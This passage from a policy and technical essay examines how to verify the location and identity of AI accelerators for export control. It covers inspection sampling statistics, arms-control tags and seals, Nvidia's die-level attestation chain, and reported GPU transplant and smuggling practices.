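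Company-1 would have struggled to meet such a request, because it would have had to remove a particular accelerator and hand it over within 48 hours. Its warehouse was full of empty casings, and the real accelerator would have been in China. The requests are also cheaper for the inspector than travelling to every site, and they may be cheaper for the owner, who does not have to host a visit. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, although nobody yet uses it to verify chip exports.

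They acknowledge that diplomatic posts would need secure storage, standard procedures for receiving chips, and staff who can identify them. To limit the expense, they suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

An owner could also move the requested serial number to a different chip. Avellar and Grunewald recognise this risk, but it is a serious problem for their scheme as they describe it, because the last step is to compare the chip's serial numbers and identifiers with the records. If embassy staff read these from the outside of the chip, they would repeat the mistake made at the warehouse. An owner who had kept ten genuine chips could relabel one for each request, then relabel it again after BIS returned it.

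Two changes would make this much harder. The embassy could power on each chip and request an attestation from it, which would require a server that accepts that type of chip. BIS could also request many chips at once. An owner with ten spares can answer ten simultaneous requests with relabelled chips, but not 50. But large requests disrupt honest owners more and would need a larger reserve stock, so attestation looks like the better remedy wherever it is available.

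### How many devices to test

BIS cannot test every server, so it needs to know how much a sample can tell it. Let *f* be the share of items that are dummies and *q* the probability that a check exposes a dummy when the inspector picks one. A randomly chosen item is then an exposed dummy with probability *f* × *q*. It gets through without raising an alarm with probability 1 − *fq*, either because it is genuine or because the check missed it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them raise no alarm is (1 − *fq*)^*n*, so the chance of detecting the fraud is

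1 − (1 − *fq*)^*n*

Suppose 5% of the items are dummies and the inspector tests 59. With a perfect test, where *q* = 1, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. If the test exposes only one dummy in five, so that *q* = 0.2, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^59, or about 45%. The inspector would need to test about 299 items to get back to 95%.

The sample needed for a 95% chance of detection grows quickly as dummies become rarer or the test gets worse:

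| Share of dummies | Perfect test (*q* = 1) | Weak test (*q* = 0.2) | Very weak test (*q* = 0.01) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 29 | 598 |
| 5% | 59 | 299 | 5,990 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 | 29,956 |

Three of these samples are larger than the whole August stock of 2,107 units, or so close to it that sampling saves little work. When *q* is zero, no sample is large enough. Suppose 105 of the 2,107 units, about 5%, were dummies with labels so convincing that an inspector had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting each. An inspector who read every label in all three warehouses would have only about a 10% chance of uncovering the fraud.

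Even these figures may be too optimistic for weak tests, because the formula assumes that checks are independent, and label checks by the same inspector are not. Suppose only one inspector in five can recognise a moved sticker. Averaged over all inspectors, *q* is still 0.2. But a single inspector who checks 59 items has about a 19% chance of finding the fraud, not 45%, and checking more items can never raise that chance above 20%. BIS would gain more by sending a second inspector or using a test that doesn't rely on visual inspection.

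The formula is also valid only if the inspector chooses the items at random. If the owner picks them, or steers the inspector towards a row of genuine machines, the share of dummies among the tested items can be zero even when the rest of the building is full of them. A small sample can also miss a lot. Super Micro's 2024 inquiry covered 11 transactions. If one sale in 20 had been diverted, and the reviewers had chosen at random and could recognise every diversion, they would have had a 43% chance of finding at least one. The chance would be lower if some of the documents they reviewed were forged.

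Genuine servers that fail to start cause false alarms. If one genuine server in 100 fails to start, a sample of 59 will contain at least one such server about 45% of the time, even without fraud. Inspectors therefore need a second step for machines that don't respond. They can open the casing to check for accelerators, which a broken server still has and a replica lacks, and then send a failed accelerator to the manufacturer for identification.

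A good test needs only a small sample when the fraud is large. If half of the 2,107 units in August 2025 were dummies, an inspector who picked five at random and requested attestations from their accelerators would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one.

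## Tags and seals in arms control

Prosecutors say the Super Micro smugglers moved labels from one box to another. Arms-control researchers studied this weakness decades earlier, when they needed to count weapons that an opponent could drive around and hide. They use tags, which identify an object uniquely, as a number plate identifies a car, and seals, which show whether anyone has opened or removed something. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 2002) explains that each needs some of the other's properties. A tag has to reveal tampering, because otherwise someone could move it to another object, and a seal needs a unique mark so that it can't simply be broken and replaced with another of the same model.

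### Turning a limit into a ban

For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos, bombers and missile submarines by satellite, because these are much harder to hide than mobile missiles. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) give the example of inspectors who see 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The country could have 120 missiles, or it could have 50 and be moving them between sites. Inspecting every site at once would distinguish these cases, but it would also show an enemy where to strike.

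Fetter and Garwin propose issuing exactly as many tags as the treaty permits weapons, and fixing one to each weapon. This turns a limit on numbers into a ban on weapons without a valid tag. Inspectors no longer need to count every weapon, because finding a single untagged one proves a violation.

The argument depends on nobody being able to copy a tag or move it unnoticed. In a later chapter, *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin (1990) calculate how much copying matters. They imagine a government that is permitted 20,000 tanks, spread over 50 sites, and secretly adds 10% more, painting each extra tank with a permitted tank's number. Every week inspectors visit two sites and read a tenth of the numbers at each. They discover the fraud only if they find the same number on two tanks. The chance of this is about 1.4% a week, or roughly 50% over a year.

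Suppose one tank in every 11 at a site is illegal. If nobody can copy the tags, those tanks have no valid tag, and an inspector who examines 40 tanks has a 1 − (10/11)^40, or 98%, chance of finding at least one of them on the first visit. Serial-number stickers on servers are like numbers painted on tanks.

The size of the permitted fleet hardly affects the chance of finding an untagged missile. In the 1989 chapter's example, a country hides 100 untagged missiles in an area open to inspection. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of spotting each missile in that part. Four inspections a year for two years would miss all 100 with a probability of (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)^800, or about 20%. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 80%, however many tagged missiles the country owns. Similarly, a registry of several million accelerators would not make an unregistered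 one harder to recognise, though inspectors would still have to enter the building that contains it.

Tags cannot reveal a stockpile at a site that nobody inspects. Fetter and Garwin argue that tags still make cheating expensive, because untagged missiles can't go to declared factories, depots or test ranges. The cheater has to build a second, secret set of facilities and staff it with people who might reveal it. This argument is weaker for AI chips. A hidden accelerator needs power and cooling but no test flights. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an owner of 1,000 hidden accelerators would lose only four or five a year and could manage without the manufacturer's repair service.

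Fetter and Garwin also doubt that inspectors would often find an untagged missile, since a government hiding one would delay or refuse the visit. Its excuses would be suspicious, but by then other countries might accept only an untagged weapon as evidence of a violation. An agreement on chips would avoid this problem if it specified in advance the consequences of refusing an inspection.

### Which part to tag

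Even a tag that cannot be removed is useless if it is on the wrong part. Fetter and Garwin give the example of a tank with such a tag on its fender. The owner could unbolt the fender and fit it to one tank after another, moving each past the inspectors to a secret warehouse. A tag on the turret would work much better, provided that the turret makes up much of the tank's value and is hard to remove or conceal, because a limit on turrets would then be nearly a limit on tanks. They would tag artillery on the barrel and armoured personnel carriers on the engine, but they find no obvious external part to tag on a helicopter.

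People are easier to tag than equipment. To limit troop numbers, the two propose identity cards that record each soldier's thumbprint, and remark that no army can use "transplantable thumbs" to pass many soldiers off as one. Equipment has no such natural link between an identifying feature and the rest of the object, so designers have to create one.

On an accelerator, the die and its memory are the nearest equivalent of the turret, because they provide the computing power. A sticker on the server's casing is like the tag on the fender, and an identity on the circuit board is too if a technician can move the package to another board.

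Missiles in canisters raise a similar difficulty, because the canister is easiest to tag but the owner could then swap the missile inside. Fetter and Garwin describe a mesh woven from a single optical fibre that would enclose the canister. Cutting the fibre would interrupt a beam of light, and the tag's electronics would record the break. The mesh would leave small openings for repairs but keep the missile and canister together.

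### Tags that are hard to copy

In the 1990s Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the reflective-particle tag for missiles and other weapons. The tag consists of flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, set at random angles in a clear adhesive on the surface of the item. A camera fixed over the tag photographs it under light from several directions, and different flakes glint each time. On a later visit the inspector repeats the photographs and compares the patterns, which are unique to each tag, according to Gonzales (2010). A forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of a great many flakes.

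Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, reports that Sandia designed reflective particle tags to resist copying and transfer even if a determined adversary held them for years. Tolk also suggests using them to confirm that nobody has replaced a component with a similar one, which is what a chip inspector would want to know. But an accelerator's package sits under a metal plate that carries away its heat, so a technician would have to take the cooling apart before an inspector could photograph a tag on the package. A tag on the edge of the board would be easier to read but would identify only the board.

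Other researchers use the item's own surface. *Tagging of Metal Objects*, an early government study by Welsko, Ballard and Meyerson, sought ways to mark weapons under a proposed freeze. A later report, *Plastic-casting intrinsic-surface unique identifier (tag)*, describes recording the microscopic bumps and scratches on a small patch of metal. An inspector takes a plastic cast of the patch, usually covers the metal with a protective label, and sends the cast to a laboratory for imaging under an electron microscope. If the item is the original, a new cast should show the same texture. The identifier is part of the surface, so it can't be peeled off and moved to another item, but the comparison takes time and the patch must not wear or corrode.

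Ultrasound can also record a pattern from the material itself. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (2003) describes a blind test in which researchers had to identify one item among five inert training models from its ultrasonic signature alone. The laboratory concluded with high confidence that the method could confirm an item was genuine. But a random guess would be right one time in five, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work on thousands of nearly identical objects. Engineers have since looked for similar patterns in the electrical behaviour of chips.

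Fetter and Garwin's electronic tag is closer to modern attestation. Each tag holds a list of secret numbers, and the inspecting country keeps a copy. When an inspector sends the right code, the tag returns its serial number, a count of earlier readings and the next secret number, then erases that number. An owner who listens to the whole exchange still cannot forge the next answer. Fetter and Garwin recognised that an owner might relay the inspector's signal to a genuine tag elsewhere, and proposed including coded time and location information in the reply.

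### Items that inspectors may not touch

Governments are reluctant to let foreigners attach anything to a nuclear warhead. In the early 1990s Sandia proposed the buddy tag, which stays near the warhead without being attached to it. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues returned to the idea in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (2017). A country receives one tag for each warhead it is allowed to own. At a short-notice inspection, it must present a tag for every warhead at the chosen site. Motion sensors in the tags show whether someone has just moved them there from elsewhere. If the country owns more warheads than tags, some sites will have too few tags.

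*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) notes that counterfeiting is the only threat to a buddy tag. Moving the tag from one item to another gains nothing, because it doesn't identify any particular item. But its security depends on an inspector who counts the warheads beside the tags. An accelerator whose identity is stored on a removable part has something like a buddy tag without that inspector. A server checking it over the network can count the identities but cannot verify that each one has an accelerator next to it.

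New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, relied on a much simpler identifier. It took effect on 5 February 2011 and limited deployed strategic warheads, the missiles and bombers that carry them, and their launchers, as NIPP (2020) summarises. Each country marked every missile and heavy bomber it owned with a unique string of letters and digits, and listed these strings in the data it shared with the other. Inspectors could compare the marking on a missile with the list, but the owner applied the marking and a painter could have copied it.

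New START could tolerate this because the identifiers were only one check among several. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that the two countries collected most of their information with their own technical means, such as satellites, and used data exchanges, notifications and inspections to confirm it. The treaty also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and building an extra one in secret would have taken a large effort.

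New START expired in February 2026. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, and the United States and Russia had used all five. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023.

### How easily testers defeated seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on seals between its inspectors' visits. One common type is a coin-sized metal cup. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inspector threads a wire through a container's fastening, joins the ends inside the seal and snaps a copper cap onto its base. Nobody should be able to open the container without cutting the wire or damaging the cup. Other seals use a loop of optical fibre. The electronic version sends pulses of light round the loop and records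 a break if they fail to return.

Roger Johnston led a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, another US weapons laboratory, that spent years trying to defeat such devices. To defeat a seal, the testers had to open it and then close or replace it without detection. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports results for 244 designs, whose prices differed by a factor of 10,000. Half were in use for critical purposes, and 46 protected nuclear material.

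The group defeated all 244 seals with basic tools and skills. The median attack took 43 seconds, used $5 worth of tools and supplies, and had taken 12 minutes to devise. Harder seals raised the average attack time to 1.4 minutes, the average cost to $78 and the average time to devise an attack to 2.3 hours. Becoming proficient often took much longer. Across 393 attacks, each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it.

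These figures measure how quickly a practised attacker can work, not how often a real inspector would be fooled. Johnston and Garcia acknowledge that sponsors rarely paid for rigorous blind tests and usually accepted a description or demonstration instead. Their team graded its defeats by how hard they were to spot. A defeat in the lowest grade fools an inspector who follows the usual procedure, while one in the highest would get past a forensic laboratory. In an earlier round covering 198 designs, the team placed about 15% of its 289 defeats in the highest grade because it knew of no technique that would reveal them. Better inspection might catch many of the rest.

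Johnston's group ran one test of detection, at a conference on security seals. It asked 72 specialists to say which food and drug packages an undergraduate had tampered with, and they did no better than chance. Food packaging is flimsier than a nuclear seal, but the specialists knew that some of the packages had been opened.

Johnston reports simple, cheap countermeasures for about 60% of the attacks and more complicated ones for another 30%. Many were better procedures, such as giving inspectors a genuine seal for comparison and destroying used seals so that forgers can't reuse the parts. A modest seal used with careful procedures can work better than a sophisticated one that nobody checks properly. The same advice would help anyone examining labels on servers.

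Expensive electronic seals did little better than cheap mechanical ones. Inspectors often trusted the electronic reader even when the seal was visibly damaged. A chip inspector could make the same mistake by accepting a valid signature from a board with fresh solder marks.

Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) warn in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that organisations come to treat stocktaking tools as security. They found radio-frequency tags easy to copy or move between objects, because the tags' designers had not expected an adversary. Officials would make the same mistake if they took Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which customers can switch off, as proof of where chips are.

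The 2005 paper also explains why treaty monitoring is harder than ordinary security. A bank owns the vault it protects, whereas in treaty monitoring the suspect owns the items and the building, has a government's resources, and may refuse to let inspectors install the seals themselves. A smuggling company has less money than a government, but it also controls the warehouse.

Johnston's group concluded that conventional seals store the wrong information, because evidence of a break-in has to survive until the inspector returns, and an intruder can erase it or fit a fresh counterfeit. The group therefore built "anti-evidence" seals, which start with a secret and erase it when someone opens them. An intruder who copies the hardware perfectly still has to guess the secret, with one chance in 65,536 if it is two bytes long and one in about 4.3 billion if it is four. Scher and Thiergart's enclosure,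 which disables an accelerator after tampering, relies on a similar irreversible change. Johnston and Warner list the drawbacks as battery life, false alarms, and intruders who get past the sensors.

Sandia has since tried to make the damage harder to hide. According to DSIAC, a US defence information service, the IAEA worries that someone could bypass and repair its seals or counterfeit them. *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024) describes a container with small beads that turn brown when somebody tampers with it.

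### How accelerators differ from weapons

| | Weapons under treaty limits | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Hundreds of missiles, or more than 140,000 tanks, guns and aircraft in the treaty planned for Europe in 1990 | Millions |
| Size | A missile needs a heavy truck or a railway wagon | One person can carry several |
| Value | Often millions of dollars each | Tens of thousands of dollars each |
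| Repair | Often at a few known depots | Usually by swapping parts in the data centre |
| Normal condition | Storage or standby, with occasional exercises | Running day and night |
| Ability to answer a challenge | Only through an added electronic tag | Built in, while the chip has power |

An accelerator is worth far less than a weapon limited by treaty, so less can be spent on tagging it. Fetter and Garwin thought a few per cent of the weapon's price acceptable. They calculated that even a $15,000 tag on every item covered by the European treaty would cost only about $2 billion. For a $30,000 accelerator, 3% is $900, which would have to cover the tag and every visit to read it. Hand-applied tags and electron microscopes might suit a small sample of suspicious chips, but for millions of chips the manufacturer would have to build in the identity.

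Small items are also harder to find. Fetter and Garwin expected cruise missiles to need stricter inspections than larger missiles for this reason, and thought repair facilities would be the best places to check them. Accelerators have no equivalent place if data-centre staff replace failed parts themselves. A manufacturer could still require a valid identity before honouring a warranty, which would at least stop smugglers from exchanging broken chips for new ones.

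Seals suit containers that stay shut for months, because any opening is suspicious, but technicians have legitimate reasons to open a server. At the failure rate already mentioned, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would replace about 45 a year, and repairs to fans, memory and network cards would break more seals. Waiting for an inspector each time would slow repairs, while letting staff fit new seals themselves would put the inspector back to trusting the owner. Fetter and Garwin warned that frequent false alarms give a cheater cover. Sealing each accelerator separately would reduce false alarms, since staff could then replace a fan without breaking a seal. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem.

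Chips are easier to check than weapons because they can respond to remote challenges. An inspector has to travel to a missile to read most tags, while a server can challenge thousands of accelerators in a day and repeat the check the next morning. Chip tracking also avoids one of the tightest constraints on weapons tags, that they must not reveal a missile's position to an attacker, because the verifier wants to know where the accelerators are. But a remote verifier sees only messages, so the link between identity and hardware matters even more than it does for an inspector standing beside a tank.

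Fetter and Garwin's main argument also depends on a condition that AI chips do not yet meet. An untagged missile proves a violation because every legal missile has a tag under the treaty. Many accelerators already in use are in no registry, so an inspector who found an unregistered H100 in a Malaysian data centre today could only ask the owner how it got there. To change this, governments would have to carry out a census like the one Aarne and Petrie propose, or set a date after which owning an unregistered chip is an offence. They would also have to define which chips count. Fetter and Garwin found the same problem with limits on soldiers, which require deciding whether an armed customs officer is a soldier.

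## Where an accelerator's identity is stored

A manufacturer can put an accelerator's identity on a printed label, in rewritable memory on the board, in a separate security chip or inside the die. The die is the closest equivalent to Fetter and Garwin's tank turret, because anyone who wants hidden computing power has to take the die.

In practice, a technician who moves a data-centre die moves the whole package. The H100's package also holds its memory, so moving it transfers nearly everything that makes the accelerator valuable. On a gaming card, the memory chips sit separately on the board, so the technician has to move those too.

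### Labels and board memory

If someone moves the package to a new board, the old board keeps its printed label, and an inspector who reads it will count the accelerator as present.

Boards also carry memory chips that hold start-up firmware and settings. In Nvidia's GPUs, the InfoROM keeps settings for the next time the GPU starts, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. A manufacturer can also store a serial number in board memory, where management software can read it remotely. But the number identifies the board, and somebody could rewrite it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker can replace a GPU's start-up firmware or remove the card from its server. A verifier should be equally cautious about a stored serial number.

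Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic* describes how a repairer moved the working processor and memory of a broken RTX 4080 Super to a board from an ordinary RTX 4080. The board's firmware was for the ordinary model, so anyone relying on it would have misidentified the processor.

### Security chips beside the accelerator

A separate security chip is harder to imitate than a stored number because it signs its responses with its own key. Some H100 boards have such a chip, which Nvidia calls an external root of trust. It starts before the GPU's own security processors and checks the first firmware they load. According to answers in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, the chip controls the board's flash memory and attests to itself and to the flash contents. Its signature therefore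 covers the stored firmware but not the GPU die that will run it.

Suppose a technician moves an H100 package to a new board and leaves the old board in the rack. The old board still has its security chip, with its key, and the flash memory that the chip reports on. If the server keeps powering the security chip, it might go on signing valid statements with no accelerator beside it. A verifier who relied on those statements to identify the accelerator would conclude that it had not moved.

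The key can also be stored outside the accelerator's board. Nvidia's GB200 system fills a rack with GPUs linked through trays of switches. According to Nvidia's documentation, separate security chips in these trays sign statements about the firmware of the switches and other components. A trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip found in many computers, holds another key and signs statements about the tray's start-up software. If a registry used a server's TPM to identify the eight accelerators inside, the owner could remove them all and the server would still respond to the registry's checks.

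A verifier also has to check which part a certificate belongs to. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device. Nvidia's certificates for these external chips lead back to one of its own root certificates, as its GPU certificates do, so a verifier who checked only that Nvidia had certified the key could accept a board chip in place of a GPU. This mistake will become easier to make as attestation spreads to more devices. A talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, described how Nvidia is extending attestation from single GPUs to whole racks, fleet monitoring and "out-of-band" checks, which don't go through the server's main processor.

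Designers still have reasons to prefer a separate chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares two proposals for enforcing rules on accelerators. One puts a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, much like the one Scher and Thiergart describe. Ansari considers this easier to protect physically, but enforcement then depends on one part. The other spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the die, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. The blocks would check usage licences rather than prove identity, but like a key in the die, they cannot be unsoldered. Both designs would serve on-chip metering, which Ansari rates as still needing research and development.

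### What a verifier sees after each move

Suppose a registered accelerator belongs in Malaysia, and a verifier checks it by inspecting labels or sending timed challenges from a nearby landmark. The table shows what the verifier would find if someone sent one part abroad and left everything else in place.

| Where the identity sits | Package moves to a board abroad | Security chip moves abroad | Whole accelerator board moves abroad |
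|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | The label is still in Malaysia | No change | The label is missing, unless someone has moved or copied it |
| Rewritable board memory | The number is still on the old board, and the owner can copy it to another | No change | The number is missing, unless someone has copied it |
| Security chip on the board | A valid answer may still arrive on time | The answer is late or missing, although the accelerator has not moved | The answer is late or missing |
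| Security chip in the host server | A valid answer still arrives on time | The answer is late or missing, although the accelerator has not moved | A valid answer still arrives on time |
| Secret in the die | The answer is late or missing | No change | The answer is late or missing |

An owner could move the security chip into a cheap machine in Malaysia, where it could keep responding, and then export the accelerator. Sending only the security chip abroad gains the owner nothing and sets off an alarm. An identity stored in the host server is weaker still, because the owner can remove the whole accelerator board without soldering.

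When the secret is stored in the die, a verifier gets a timely answer only if the die is nearby. The security and arithmetic circuits share one piece of silicon, so nobody can cut them apart and expect both to work. If someone moves the die to a new board, the old board can no longer sign as that GPU. An attacker with a laboratory might still extract the secret, but that would copy the identity without moving the die.

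### How Nvidia's identity chain works

Nvidia keeps the H100's identity in the die. It introduced this system for confidential computing, which lets customers process private data on machines that someone else controls. Much of the design is proprietary, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from patents, public documents and the messages that pass between a GPU and its software. The process runs as follows:

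1. During manufacture, a secret called the Device Identity Key goes into fuses in the die. Fuses are tiny links that a factory can set once and nobody can reset. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, it runs code from read-only memory inside the die. The GPU then loads the next piece of firmware and checks that Nvidia signed it.
3. The GPU measures its firmware by computing a short digital summary, which changes if the firmware changes. It combines this measurement with the fused secret to derive a second key pair, the attestation key.
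4. The GPU uses its Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the public half of the attestation key.
5. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. They cover the attestation key, the device, the facility that provisioned it, the model and Nvidia's root authority. The verifier checks that each one vouches for the next and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them.
6. The verifier sends a challenge. The GPU returns a report that contains the challenge and 64 records of measurements, signed with the attestation key.
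7. The verifier compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

Three of the five certificates reach the verifier through the driver, which is software on the owner's machine. A dishonest owner could supply a false root certificate and build a convincing chain on top of it. The verifier therefore discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

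The two keys have different uses in a registry. If *s* is the fused secret and *m* is the measurement of the firmware, the attestation key *K* is

*K* = *f*(*s*, *m*)

where *f* is a function that always gives the same key for the same inputs. Another die has a different *s*, so it derives a different key even with identical firmware. The same die also derives a different key after an update that changes *m*. A registry that listed attestation keys would lose track of chips whenever owners updated the measured firmware. It should list the public half of the Device Identity Key, which stays the same for the life of the die, and use the certificate chain to connect the current attestation key to it.

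Revocation could help with false reports of broken chips. If an owner reported an accelerator as destroyed, Nvidia could revoke its certificate, and the die would fail any later attestation. The die could still compute, though, so revocation would not stop someone from using it secretly.

Published accounts differ on which part of the GPU produces the signature. Gu and colleagues found that a talk at Nvidia's conference named one security processor and Nvidia's patents named another, while the forum answers name a third. This makes no difference to a transplant because all three are on the H100 die.

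### What the report covers

The finished result lists a unique identifier for the GPU, its model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether secure start-up and debugging are switched on. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the reference list of these entries, doesn't include the board's serial number. An optional entry identifies the GPU's connections to switches, which gives some information about its surroundings. But if a technician moved an H100 package from one standard board to another with the same firmware, the results before and after the move could look the same. This is mostly harmless for export control, because the identity and the computing power have moved together.

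The measurements cover some hardware. When an H100 develops a memory fault, a repair procedure can permanently switch off the faulty channel so that the GPU keeps working. Nvidia warned customers that this changes the measurements, and that drivers older than version r550.127.05 would wrongly fail the repaired GPUs. A verifier can therefore detect one kind of change inside the package. A correct memory configuration is still weaker evidence than a test that runs a demanding workload on the memory.

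The verifier also has to trust how the secret got into the die. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on the supply chains of secure chips, describes a common practice in which an outside party generates the key and burns it into the chip. That party could keep a copy. The chip could instead generate its own key from electrical noise, or derive one from the physical variations that Tee and Happel hope to measure. Nvidia states that each Blackwell GPU's private key is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system", but this describes the finished GPU and doesn't rule out a copy made at the factory. American export officials may be content to trust Nvidia, but a Chinese inspector verifying a treaty probably would not be, since anyone with copies of the keys could make absent chips appear present.

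### Packages with more than one die

The argument for putting the key in the die is simplest for a GPU with only one large die, such as the H100. It is more complicated for the next generation, Blackwell, because each of its data-centre GPUs, such as the B200, has two large dies in one package. A link that carries 10 terabytes per second joins the two dies, and Nvidia calls the pair "a unified single GPU".

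Attestation also treats the B200's two dies as one GPU. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same process and entries as for the H100's generation, so the verifier receives one identifier for the package, with no separate entry for each die. Intel (2026), whose attestation service can check a GPU together with the server's protected software, also lists the B200 as a GPU rather than a pair of dies.

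Nvidia has not disclosed which of the two dies holds the signing key, whether the other has its own key, or whether one checks the other when the GPU starts. *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis*, TechInsights' study of a B200 that the firm removed from a Supermicro server, identifies a single die design in the package, the GB102-A01. If both dies follow that design, each probably has its own security circuits and fuses, and Nvidia could have given each a secret. This is a guess from the layout, and a circuit can be present but unused.

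What a B200's signature proves depends on which of its two large dies hold active keys and whether either die checks the other. If only one die holds an active key and neither checks the other, the signature shows only that one die is present, and the verifier has to infer that the rest of the GPU is there because it would be difficult to remove. If the GPU won't start or reports a fault when the second die is missing, the same signature is good evidence that both are present. The verifier would have stronger evidence if each die signed the challenge with its own key, though two signatures would not show that the link between the dies works.

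For now, this gap is unlikely to help smugglers. The dies and memory share a sealed package with very dense connections, and Gu and colleagues point out that opening modern GPU packages carries a high risk of destroying the silicon. An owner would have to separate two dies, keep both working and rebuild the high-speed connections around at least the one that was removed. Moving the whole package to another board is much easier, and both dies then stay with whichever key they have.

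The problem would be more serious if a manufacturer put the key in a small die that handled only communication and left the arithmetic to larger dies. The small die would be like a security chip on a board, except that removing it would mean opening the package. The verifier would then rely on the strength of the package, rather than on the key and the arithmetic circuits being inseparable parts of one piece of silicon. A registry therefore needs to know which die holds the key in other designers' chips before it accepts their signatures.

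The same uncertainty applies to Nvidia's next generation. The Rubin GPU also has two dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and 72 of these GPUs work together in a rack as though they were one accelerator. A registry therefore has to specify whether it counts dies, packages or racks. If it counted the rack as one accelerator and accepted one signature for it, the owner could remove 71 GPUs and still provide that signature. The registry could prevent this by requiring a signature from each package, and it wouldn't have to wait for Nvidia to explain what happens inside the package.

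### Evidence that people can move the parts

Repairers and factories in China already move GPUs from one board to another, at least for gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* cites a factory manager who told the Financial Times of taking apart more than 4,000 cards in one month, up from about 1,000 the month before. Such factories turned gaming cards into AI accelerators for small AI laboratories and public enterprises that had not stockpiled enough chips before American sanctions tightened. Some fitted new coolers, and others reportedly moved the processors and memory to new boards.

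A later video, in TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards*, shows a more automated operation. Robotic arms take the processors from gaming cards, and other machines place them, along with the memory, on custom boards that fit in server racks. A video posted online is weaker evidence than a factory inspection, and it cannot show how many of the finished cards work reliably. But together with the manager's account, it suggests that gaming GPUs are being transplanted on a large scale and not just by hobbyists.

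The evidence for restricted data-centre GPUs is less direct. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that about a dozen companies repair them, mostly H100s and their predecessor, the A100. One repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and has a test room that can hold 256 servers. Another can repair up to 200 a month. The companies' services include diagnosing and repairing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. The story does not mention moving packages to new boards, and a repairer who can replace a fan or a failed component may not be able to move a package.

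The first company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) to repair a GPU. If a package transplant cost a similar amount, an owner could afford one for an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars. The price of an ordinary repair is only a rough guide, though, because a failed transplant could also destroy the package.

*The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), by the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus, describes Chinese repair shops that salvage working chips from the dead boards of restricted GPUs and rebuild cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. One man the reporters met did not consider it difficult to take a GPU off a board and solder it back on. Nvidia cannot legally supply replacements for restricted products in China, so repairers have a strong reason to reuse parts.

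The reporters also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips video cards and ships the GPUs to companies in China, in breach of export controls. This is the closest known case to an identity transplant, since the dies leave the country and the boards can stay behind. Stripped cards do turn up on the second-hand market. One forum discussion, *Nvidia RTX 3090 sent in to repairer was missing the GPU*, concerns a card that arrived for repair without its GPU or any of its memory chips. If a registry had identified these cards by labels or board numbers, the leftover boards could have passed for complete cards. But the buyer was avoiding customs controls, and no verifier was checking where the cards were.

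These cases are a problem mainly for registries that rely on labels, board memory or security chips beside the accelerator. They aren't evidence that anyone has separated a fused identity key from its die. The repairers wanted GPUs that would run, and their customers didn't need to pass attestation. A GPU can work on a custom board and still fail attestation if its firmware doesn't match Nvidia's published values. If it passes, it does so under its original identity, which helps a verifier find it.

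Nvidia or a government laboratory could test this by moving a registered H100 package to another board and requesting attestations from both boards. According to the published design, the new board should return the original Device Identity Certificate, and the old board should be unable to sign as a GPU. Repeating the test with a B200 would show whether its identity also moves with the package, but not which of the two dies stores it.

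## Binding the parts of an accelerator to one another

An identity key inside the die stays with the computing power, but not every tracking proposal puts the key there. Avellar and Grunewald would let manufacturers keep the keys for location checks in a TPM or something similar, and a TPM is often a separate chip. A manufacturer that stores the key outside the die has to bind it to the die in some other way. A manufacturer that puts several dies in one package, as in the B200, also has to bind the parts together.

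The available designs differ in what they tie together and in what a verifier can learn from them:

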